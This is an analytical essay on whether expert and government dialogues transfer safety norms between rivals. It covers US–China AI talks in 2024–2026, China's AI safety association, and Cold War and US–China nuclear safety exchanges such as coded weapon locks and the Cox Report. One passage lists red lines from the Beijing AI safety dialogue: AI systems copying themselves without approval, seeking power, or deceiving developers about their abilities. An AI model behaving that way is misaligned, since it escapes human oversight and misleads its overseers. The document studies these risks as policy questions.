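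At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American case against missile defences. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited these defences. Adler treats this as the spread of an idea from American experts to the Soviet government. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign, including the cost of its own system and fear of superior American technology.

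Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows such contacts to the end of the Cold War and pays closer attention to scientists' access to leaders. Very few people decided Soviet security policy, so scientists with foreign contacts were usually shut out, but those who reached the top leader could change policy quickly. Some did under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 his adviser, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, helped an American environmental group install earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. Gorbachev had suspended testing the year before, so the project cannot explain that decision, but it did put American monitors on Soviet soil, which Soviet officials had resisted for decades.

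Sceptics reply that leaders listen to experts only when it suits them. Many of the arguments that succeeded under Gorbachev were already circulating under Leonid Brezhnev, and the difference was that Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. This is a strong objection, but a leader who wants a new policy still needs a workable version of it, and experts who have spent years preparing one can determine which version he gets. Haas proposed a demanding test, in which researchers identify a credible alternative that the government would otherwise have chosen and show how the experts prevented that choice.

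On this evidence, dialogue among AI researchers could produce nothing for years and then matter a great deal after an accident or a change of leadership. Defenders of an unsuccessful dialogue can therefore always excuse it by saying that the right moment has not arrived.

### Whether engagement with China failed

Americans have had a broader version of this argument about China policy since the 1990s. In *The China Reckoning* (2018), Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had served in the Obama administration, argued that Washington had expected trade and diplomacy to open China politically and economically, and that neither had done so. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) says the old policy was based on two assumptions: that engagement would make China more liberal, and that shared long-term interests would lead to cooperation.

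Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, argues that critics of engagement have misdescribed its goal. He cites a speech in which President Clinton listed the areas where he hoped engagement would draw China into international arrangements: security, trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment and human rights. Johnston argues that China supported existing norms more in 2019 than in 1997 in all of these areas except human rights, where he finds no progress and in some respects considerable regression.

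Johnston quotes officials who were careful not to promise democracy in China. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said in 1997 that political progress was "by no means inevitable". But that same year Clinton compared China's future with the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston takes him to have meant growing pressure from Chinese society rather than a democratic government. That is possible, but listeners could reasonably have heard a stronger prediction.

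Johnston also credits engagement with making Chinese society more liberal. Surveys show that educated city dwellers and people with more exposure to the outside world tend to be less nationalistic. This evidence has the problem that Shalizi and Thomas describe, because people who already hold liberal views are probably more likely to seek foreign contacts.

Much of the dispute is over what to compare China with. Johnston compares it with its own position in 1997, while his opponents compare it with the open and cooperative country they think Washington was hoping for. The two sides also weigh issues differently. China's tariffs fell sharply after it joined the World Trade Organization, but a critic may care more about the South China Sea. That issue was not on Clinton's list, and Johnston agrees that China is an obvious outlier there.

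Neither Johnston nor the critics of engagement can observe what China would have done without it. The critics suppose that the United States would have begun to contain China about twenty years earlier and would now be more secure. Johnston thinks a hostile, isolated China might have armed faster and helped North Korea and Iran build nuclear weapons. His evidence also does not show that American policy caused China's greater support for a norm after 1997. China might, for example, have joined climate efforts because its own cities were polluted.

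Other writers blame how Washington carried out the policy. The political scientist John Ikenberry, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2022), says the main mistake was to let China into the liberal economic system without attaching more conditions. America's success in curbing Chinese nuclear exports to Iran gives his view some support. Aaron Friedberg thinks Washington underestimated how resilient and ruthless the Communist Party would be. *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a review of his book *Getting China Wrong* in The National Interest, answers that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet", but without a deadline for success, no evidence could refute that defence.

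CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China exploited American overtures while it kept building its power to coerce others. This objection would stand even if engagement had changed some Chinese policies. A developer deciding whether to share safety research faces the same concern on a smaller scale, that sharing could strengthen a rival's capabilities.

### Influence in both directions

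Most of this literature treats one party as the teacher. Olson notes that Johnston's book says little about how Chinese officials changed their foreign counterparts. Chinese diplomats had some success at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, where they helped win agreement that economic and social rights have equal standing with political ones. The United States endorsed the declaration. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of the United States, replied to Campbell and Ratner in *Did America Get China Wrong?* that his colleagues might be equally disillusioned with America, and found the country they had studied for years increasingly unrecognisable.

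A developer that enters talks to spread its safety norms may end up with weaker norms itself. Its staff might learn that a competitor released a model without outside testing and suffered no penalty, and conclude that their own company could do the same.

A rival can also adopt norms to compete. Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan (2022), in *Pathways to socialisation*, call this competitive socialisation. In their account, China first rejected the norms of international peacekeeping, then passively accepted them and finally set out to learn them, because doing so raised its status against Western powers. Their historical example is Japan after 1868, whose leaders studied Western law, diplomacy and military practice to resist the West. Japan's institutions changed profoundly, although its leaders felt no fellowship with Western countries. A safety norm may therefore take hold without friendly feeling,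 but Japan also used what it had learned to challenge the West.

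## Whether dialogues on AI reach the people who decide

Soviet scientists with foreign contacts changed nuclear policy only when the leader listened to one of them. Executives at dozens of companies decide which AI models to train and when to release them, and governments can overrule those decisions if they have the legal power and want to use it. A dialogue can therefore affect a release by including people from the companies or by convincing officials who can overrule them.

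Chinese officials are well placed to give such orders. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how regulators there already require companies to register and test models, although they built the system mainly to control AI-generated content online. The American government is less willing to give such orders. President Trump wrote on the morning of a September 2026 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". An American negotiator who learned something useful from the Chinese would struggle to impose it on OpenAI.

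### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one, which included staff from the agencies that regulate AI companies. Neither delegation included a developer. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions.

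On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include this statement, but it came with no definitions and no means of verifying compliance. A newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). That is plausible, but the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and an American arms control official publicly asked China to match it twelve days before the Geneva talks. Washington might have obtained the statement through ordinary nuclear diplomacy. The statement also concerns armed forces and requires no action from AI developers.

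Formal contact on AI risks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a dialogue between the governments, but said nothing about its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and could begin in four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen weeks.

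Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of wider consultations on trade. He Lifeng far outranks anyone China sent to Geneva, but he works on economic policy, while the Geneva delegation included regulators. No developer is known to have attended the New York meeting.

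Trump and Xi endorsed the results in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China announced the same measures but kept the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as promising another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text as promising one "in November 2026". Neither text imposed a duty on any company. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

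The heads of two American developers were in New York that week, but they were there to address the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Next, governments would build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Bessent's alert channel closely resembles Amodei's request. But Bessent had discussed the channel with He Lifeng three days before Amodei spoke, so the speech cannot have prompted it. Private lobbying by the companies might have, though nobody has published evidence of it.

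On 10 November Bessent said that in the next round the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would have brought the talks much closer to decisions developers make. But China's public summary did not list the subject, and a week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

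Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no written statement released after the talks that mentioned the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

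It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later the Chinese business magazine Caixin, introducing a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as due that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). By early December neither government had publicly reported a separate session or a cancellation. They may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If so, it is hard to see how the two sides compared testing methods, which is work for specialists.

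These contacts reached the top of both governments, which is an achievement given how little the two sides had discussed AI before 2024. But no one has shown that the contacts changed a developer's decision. The measure that did bind companies during the Shenzhen summit was the American rule on renting advanced chips abroad, which China opposed. It took effect on the day the presidents met.

### Experts who meet without their governments

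Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Because the participants do not speak for their governments, they can discuss ideas that officials would have to reject, and the organisers can invite companies.

Dialogues on AI do not always include the companies that matter. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The meetings may have helped American developers understand Chinese thinking better, but any lessons could reach Chinese developers only through the experts who attended.

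The International Dialogues on AI Safety have more influential participants than most dialogues on AI. The scientists who lead them include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The dialogues took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese participants have included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, the State Council.

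Each meeting produced a public statement. In Oxford, the group asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, it agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do any of these things. In Venice, it asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to develop ways of verifying safety claims across borders. These requests were demanding, because a developer that followed them would have to give up money or delay products. But the scientists who signed the statements mostly had no say over those budgets and products.

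One of the scientists' co-signatories in Beijing, Zhang Peng, was in a position to decide, as chief executive of Zhipu AI. Two months later, his company was the only Chinese one among the first sixteen to promise a frontier safety framework at the Seoul summit. Contact with the scientists may have encouraged him, but it is just as likely that he was already willing to sign safety statements, and we cannot tell which from the order of events.

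The participants' access to the Chinese government is easier to establish than their influence on it. Fu and Xue have long careers in and around government. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his years of teaching and research at Tsinghua. The letter suggests that China's leaders respect him, but it is weak evidence that they share his views on AI risk. Ideas have also spread in other ways. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected foreign policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, to argue that AI risks had become a global problem. The citation shows that the report reached the think tank, which could have read it without any dialogue.

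Unofficial and official talks also overlap. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article about the November agenda from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with core participants in unofficial dialogues and with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It says the governments should define a "major risk", then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. In May, four months before the governments agreed to a channel, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had called for communication about AI incidents. She may have influenced them, but officials could easily have taken the idea from the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963.

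### From foreign conferences to Chinese leaders

The most detailed case for influence concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It links universities, state-backed research centres and groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

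Singer and colleagues describe a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Some later joined international meetings and statements, including the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. There is good evidence that they took part. Singer and colleagues also argue that the invitations made the subject respectable in China by showing that foreign governments took it seriously. This is an interpretation, but a reasonable one given Johnston's findings on status in arms control.

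The step from the meetings to the association is also well documented. Fu, Yao and Xue all became leading figures in the association, which has called itself China's version of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States first announced such institutes in November 2023. China would probably not have created a counterpart when it did without them, so contact, or at least foreign example, is a likely cause of the association's existence.

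The association's standing in Beijing is less clear. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They suspect the government backs the association mainly to have a place in international discussions.

Singer and colleagues infer that the association "may be influencing" China's leadership, citing a speech Xi gave in the months after its launch. But Chinese leaders had used similar language before the association existed. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told an audience in Davos that a driver needs reliable brakes before pressing the accelerator. The association cannot have prompted those statements, though its founders might have.

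The phrase "under human control" has a similar history. When Xi used it at the White House in September 2026, Roytburg thought it echoed speakers at the Security Council the day before. But Chinese ethical guidelines from 2021, issued by a government committee that Xue Lan chaired, already said that AI should always remain under human control. This earlier use supports the idea that experts like Xue can get phrases into official documents, but weakens the idea that the recent dialogues supplied this one.

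Nobody has documented a case in which the leaders' language changed a developer's conduct. The main criticism of the association is that it was not designed to bring about such changes. Singer and colleagues found that it mostly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test models itself. Its form lets China take part in safety discussions without placing binding requirements on Chinese developers that might slow them down. Its name is also a compromise, with "development" placed before "safety" in Chinese.

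Some member institutions test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Their tests cover risks ranging from politically embarrassing answers to help with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes uncertain. Singer and colleagues expect the association's main effect to be giving these institutions and their experts more influence in China. If they are right, foreign contact has strengthened people who might one day write China's safety rules, much as arms control talks strengthened specialists in its Foreign Ministry. The association's existence is weak evidence about what Chinese companies themselves have promised and done.

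### Improving safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes talks that would require much less of the two governments. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this necessary for its own security. The two then share information about new threats and about methods for finding and reducing dangerous abilities. Officials would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and the rest would take place in unofficial dialogues. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the plan does not rely on them.

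He thinks the United States should refuse if China offers to do more on safety in return for chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. The September talks came uncomfortably close to this arrangement, since the same officials discussed AI and trade in the same consultations, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. There is no public evidence that safety was traded for chips.

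Several Chinese experts want something similar. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers narrow exchanges on testing, along with joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept a framework that the United States defined alone. That would be a problem for any exchange in which Americans do most of the teaching. Sheehan says the learning should go both ways, because China has more experience running a detailed regulatory system for AI.

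The proposal changes who the talks need to reach. If each government already wants safer AI, the talks need to get a useful method to the people who test models, who rarely attend summits, rather than persuade a president. A meeting between specialists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and their American counterparts might therefore do more than one between Bessent and He Lifeng. Under the proposal, contact can also achieve less than many supporters of engagement claim, since the will to act must come from inside each country, and without it better methods will go unused. It is also difficult to decide which methods are safe to hand over, and Sheehan would favour those that add far more safety than capability.

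Sheehan also values what each side learns about the other. Without information, leaders assume that the rival is ignoring safety, which gives them a reason to ignore it too. He thinks a long technical conversation makes it obvious whether the other side has worked on a problem, though he does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who simply says that his government takes a risk "very seriously". Such a conversation probably does show whether the people in the room have worked on the problem. But China tends to send its most concerned and best-informed experts, who may know a great deal about a test that no Chinese company runs.

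Critics suspect that a rival enters talks to buy time, since a government pleased with a dialogue may put off export controls that would endanger it. The events of 2026 do not support this fear about chips, because Washington tightened its controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already complained that the United States was calling for cooperation while restricting exports. It is harder to rule out that talks delay action at home, because either government could point to the dialogue when asked why it has not made its own developers do more.

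Talks can also bring governments prestige. Roytburg argues that Xi's language let Beijing present itself as the responsible power while Trump rejected new rules. China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Bessent listed the Shenzhen understanding on military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Wanting prestige is not always a bad motive, since it helped bring China into the nuclear test ban. But other countries could detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away and complain, whereas they have no comparable way of knowing whether a Chinese or American company skipped a safety test.

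## Sharing nuclear weapons safety with rivals

American scientists and officials have tried several times to help rival nuclear powers prevent accidental detonations and keep unauthorized people from getting their weapons. The Americans had working safety devices to offer, which the AI talks of 2026 mostly lacked, and some rivals asked for the devices. These attempts are therefore a good test of transferability, the premise that a rival who wants a safety practice can obtain it and make it work.

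### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, so a thief, a rebellious officer or an ally acting alone could not use a weapon in their possession. The locks mattered most in Europe, where the United States kept many warheads close to allied forces. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American units, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

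Early locks were simple, essentially combination locks on the circuit that armed the weapon. A competent weapons engineer who heard that the Americans used such a device, and why, could design one without seeing a drawing. Engineers later moved the lock deep inside the warhead, so that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it, and made it disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. These locks are still easy to explain, but each has to fit one particular warhead, and most of the difficulty lies in building the lock in without making the weapon unreliable.

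In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared some of this technology with rivals and withheld the rest. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003 and Russia from 1994 to 2007. The Soviet Union learned about the early locks. China and Pakistan received basic help with protecting nuclear material and sites, but not the advanced locks. American scientists shared far more complex knowledge about warhead safety with Russia.

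Ding argues that political will is enough to share a simple technology, but that sharing a complex one also requires scientists who have worked together before and trust each other. Hostility alone does not explain the pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Cuba in October 1962, while Americans were telling the Soviets about the locks. The Clinton administration kept the advanced locks from China, even though it got on much better with Beijing than Washington had with Moscow in 1962.

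### Whether the Soviets learned from the Americans

Americans described the early locks in a public speech, at the 1963 Pugwash conference of scientists and through officials, so the idea almost certainly reached people in Moscow who could use it. The US government had a selfish reason to make sure it did, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

Soviet engineers later fitted coded locks to their own weapons, but it is much less certain that they did so because of the American message. Soviet leaders had long worried about losing control of nuclear weapons to their own officers, and kept many warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. In October 1962 they also had warheads in Cuba, thousands of kilometres from Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis could have pushed both governments towards stricter controls without either learning from the other.

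Copied mistakes showed where Venezuela's list of tax havens came from, but coded locks look much the same whether they were copied or invented independently. A Soviet design document that cited the American devices would be good evidence of influence, and a Soviet plan for locks from before 1961 would be good evidence against it, but the archives that might hold either are mostly closed. Even if the Americans influenced the Soviets, Pugwash may deserve little of the credit, because Soviet officials could read the speech without meeting anyone.

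The American messages probably led the Soviet Union to adopt locks sooner, or at least made locks easier to argue for in Moscow. Evidence for stronger claims, such as that the Soviet Union would otherwise have gone without them, is weak. The case is better evidence that the idea of a lock could be transferred between rivals, because Soviet engineers needed no American parts, drawings or training to build their own.

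### Why the later locks were harder to share

If the United States helped a rival install an advanced lock on its warheads, both countries would have to reveal secret details of their weapons to each other. An American engineer would have to describe parts of an American warhead to explain how her colleagues placed the lock so that nobody could bypass it. The rival's engineers would have to describe their own warhead before she could tell them where a lock might go. She could pass on much of her skill, such as knowing which faults tend to appear in testing, only by working beside them.

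The recipient must also trust the device. A lock that stops a thief from using a warhead could also stop its owner if the supplier kept a secret code or hid a switch in it. Pakistani officials feared such hidden access when the United States offered to help secure their arsenal after the September 2001 attacks. They accepted help with guarding their sites but preferred to design their own locks.

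Some AI safety methods are also easier to share than others. A developer can publish the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities, and its rivals can write their own tests. Software that monitors a model during training is more like an advanced lock. Installing it could reveal how a rival trains its models, and the rival would reasonably wonder what else the software does.

American and Russian scientists overcame these obstacles. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites, and in 1992 their weapons laboratories began working together directly, largely to protect Russian nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. In 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange information about warhead safety and security. By then many of the scientists knew one another and had learned which subjects they could discuss without revealing a weapon's design. Ding credits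 this earlier work with making the complex exchange possible.

Russia differed from China and Pakistan in other ways too. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the work with Russia. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he notes that Americans and Russians met as equals, with 1,054 and 715 nuclear tests behind them, whereas China had carried out about 45 and had more to learn. Russian laboratories were also desperate for money, and the United States paid for much of the cooperation. With only one complex success among four cases, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. There is also little public evidence of what Russia changed in its warheads as a result, so the case is better evidence of what scientists can share than of what their governments then do.

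### The exchange between American and Chinese laboratories

China asked for help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, well before the period that Ding studied. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought the request back from a 1982 visit to the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The treaty is mainly meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and China had been a nuclear power since 1964.

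Contact became more serious in 1994. In February General Qian Shaojun, a senior defence science official, toured the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) with Hu Side, who soon became head of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Hecker went to Beijing in March and found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent" at a civilian nuclear institute. In October he and four colleagues visited the weapons academy in Mianyang.

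The Americans concluded that China kept its warheads safe mostly through strict handling rules. Its designs apparently lacked one-point safety, the assurance that a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at any single point. They also apparently did not use insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in working on such problems. Hecker recommended a programme that included weapons safety, basic research, civilian uses for the laboratories and the protection of nuclear material.

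The State Department confined the exchange to nuclear material and arms control. Many officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. This complicates Ding's explanation. Washington never offered Chinese engineers an American safety design, so they never tried and failed to master one. Ding could reply that officials would have been less afraid if the laboratories had worked together for longer. Hecker was counting on that, and hoped that success with permitted subjects would lead to work on more sensitive ones.

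According to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), even at its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and each country covered its own costs. A committee from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the White House and the arms control agency approved every topic. Livermore's counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and questioned American scientists when they returned from China. The Americans travelled as a group and brought their own interpreters.

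The main result was a demonstration of materials protection, control and accounting at the civilian institute near Beijing. This combination of barriers, measuring instruments and records keeps plutonium and uranium from disappearing unnoticed. Hecker says the demonstration lasted a week in June 1998, while Johnston and colleagues date its formal dedication to 21 July. Scientists from both countries showed Chinese officials and plant managers how the parts worked together, and published a guide in English and Chinese. The method was far easier to share than an advanced lock because they could do all this in a civilian building without discussing a warhead.

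In late 1998 the two sides drew up a preliminary schedule for installing one of the techniques at a Chinese plant that made nuclear fuel. Installing it would have taken the exchange from demonstrating a method to using it. The two sides also planned joint work on detecting secret nuclear tests.

### The Cox Report and its critics

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate transfers of technology to China. The committee began with transfers connected to satellite launches and added the nuclear laboratories to its investigation that October. The public version of its report, released in May 1999, ran to 871 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). Only about 35 pages concerned nuclear weapons, but they caused the uproar over the report.

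The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Its best-known evidence was a classified Chinese document that an informant brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained information about the W-88, a compact warhead carried on submarine missiles. The committee also attacked the laboratory exchange, arguing that visits helped China pick out American weapons scientists to approach for secrets and that Chinese scientists had misled the United States about their objectives.

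Johnston, who also wrote *Social States*, and his colleagues in a group at Stanford replied that the committee had offered no evidence that secrets leaked through the exchange. They also complained that it had not discussed the controls on visitors and topics. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the group's account of the exchange, was not neutral, since he worked at Livermore and had helped write the bilingual guide. But his description of the controls is specific, and he was right that showing the two sides met is not enough to support a charge of espionage.

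The complaint that Chinese scientists misled their visitors has more support now than it had in 1999. In October 1994 they told the Americans that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They did not mention that their academy was carrying out a test that same week. Hecker learned of it later, and cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard showing that it was meant to demonstrate the principles of a more advanced warhead, a step towards missiles that carry several warheads. China did demonstrate insensitive explosives in its final declared test, in July 1996, so the scientists' statement about safety was true but incomplete. The 1996 test also means that China made this safety improvement without American help.

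### What espionage supplied and what the exchange supplied

The CIA assembled a team from the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories to assess the damage, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed its work. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), the team found that China had obtained classified information through espionage. The information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs, but had not led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed weapons by April 1999. The Jeremiah panel agreed with these findings.

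The team also listed other sources of China's progress, including Chinese research, publications, leaks to the press and contact with foreign scientists, and said that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined". The assessment therefore confirms that espionage took place but does not show whether the exchange contributed anything to China's weapons.

The informant's document reached the CIA in 1995, before the workshops began in 1996, so nothing in it can have come from the workshops or the 1998 demonstration. The subjects officials approved were also remote from weapons design. Knowing how to measure and store plutonium securely does not help anyone make a smaller warhead. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out as the source. Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in the 1980s, before the later programme's controls existed, and nobody has established where the W-88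 information leaked. The government investigated Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

China may have learned from its visits how Americans ran a weapons laboratory. Hecker believes its scientists cared more about this than about the details of American weapons, because that knowledge stays useful for longer. The Chinese academy later rebuilt itself along broadly American lines, with strong basic science and computer modelling. Hecker presents this account as an answer to the charge of theft, but a critic could reply that it concedes something worse, that a rival came to American laboratories partly to get better at running a nuclear weapons programme, and succeeded. Much of this learning probably came from published work and from Chinese scientists who had trained at American universities,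 and little of it from workshops on guarding nuclear material.

The reassuring judgements made in 1999 about China's nuclear arsenal no longer hold. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on the suspected thefts, quotes President Clinton as saying in April of that year that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in fifteen years. China may now have 600 warheads. Hecker does not think anyone can tell from public evidence how much China's nuclear programme gained from the stolen designs.

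The Jeremiah panel drew a different lesson from the affair than Congress did, warning in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) that concern for secrets should not obscure what the United States gained from contact with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists, including on safety. The panel called for a separate assessment of these contacts. The Cox committee had asked for something similar, complaining that the government had never properly weighed the contacts' risks against their benefits.

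### Two conditions in a letter

China formally broke off the exchange. In February 1999, its nuclear testing institute told the Americans that work on detecting tests would have to wait. Soon afterwards, a senior Chinese arms control official withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that his presence would inflame passions further. China then ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

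By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose resuming cooperation. General Qian replied through Hu Side that Brooks must also state in the letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal", but not to say that the United States had benefited, because the Cox Report had convinced too many officials otherwise. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

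They did not, partly for personal reasons. Many people in China had believed the Cox Report too, and even friends and relatives of the scientists who had built the country's bombs now thought the scientists had copied them. Hu said the affair had hurt both him and Qian. Barack Obama supported reviving the exchange when he ran for president in 2008, but his administration did not put the two conditions in writing either.

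An accusation of theft can therefore end safety cooperation that had nothing to do with the theft, and the damage can last for decades. The US–China dialogue on AI faces the same risk, since it began less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation.

### What lasted

Cooperation continued with China's civilian nuclear organisations, and its results are fairly well documented. American laboratories took part in a second, larger demonstration near Beijing in 2005. Before the 2008 Olympics, they helped improve physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. It opened in 2016 and also trains people from other countries in the region.

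The best evidence that contact caused some of this improvement is the training of five Chinese scientists, who by July 1994 had completed long stays at American laboratories to study how to account for nuclear material. Hecker says they formed the foundation of China's safeguards system, which they applied first to its two nuclear power plants. He also credits the International Atomic Energy Agency, which China joined in 1984. China was about to build dozens of reactors and would have needed such a system anyway, so the American training probably affected how soon China had one and how good it was.

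Persuasion took longer than training. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they told him it was not a problem in China. He says they changed their minds only after several visits and workshops, in which Americans described the September 11 attacks and nuclear material left unguarded at a former Soviet test site. The approaching Olympics also gave them their own reason to listen.

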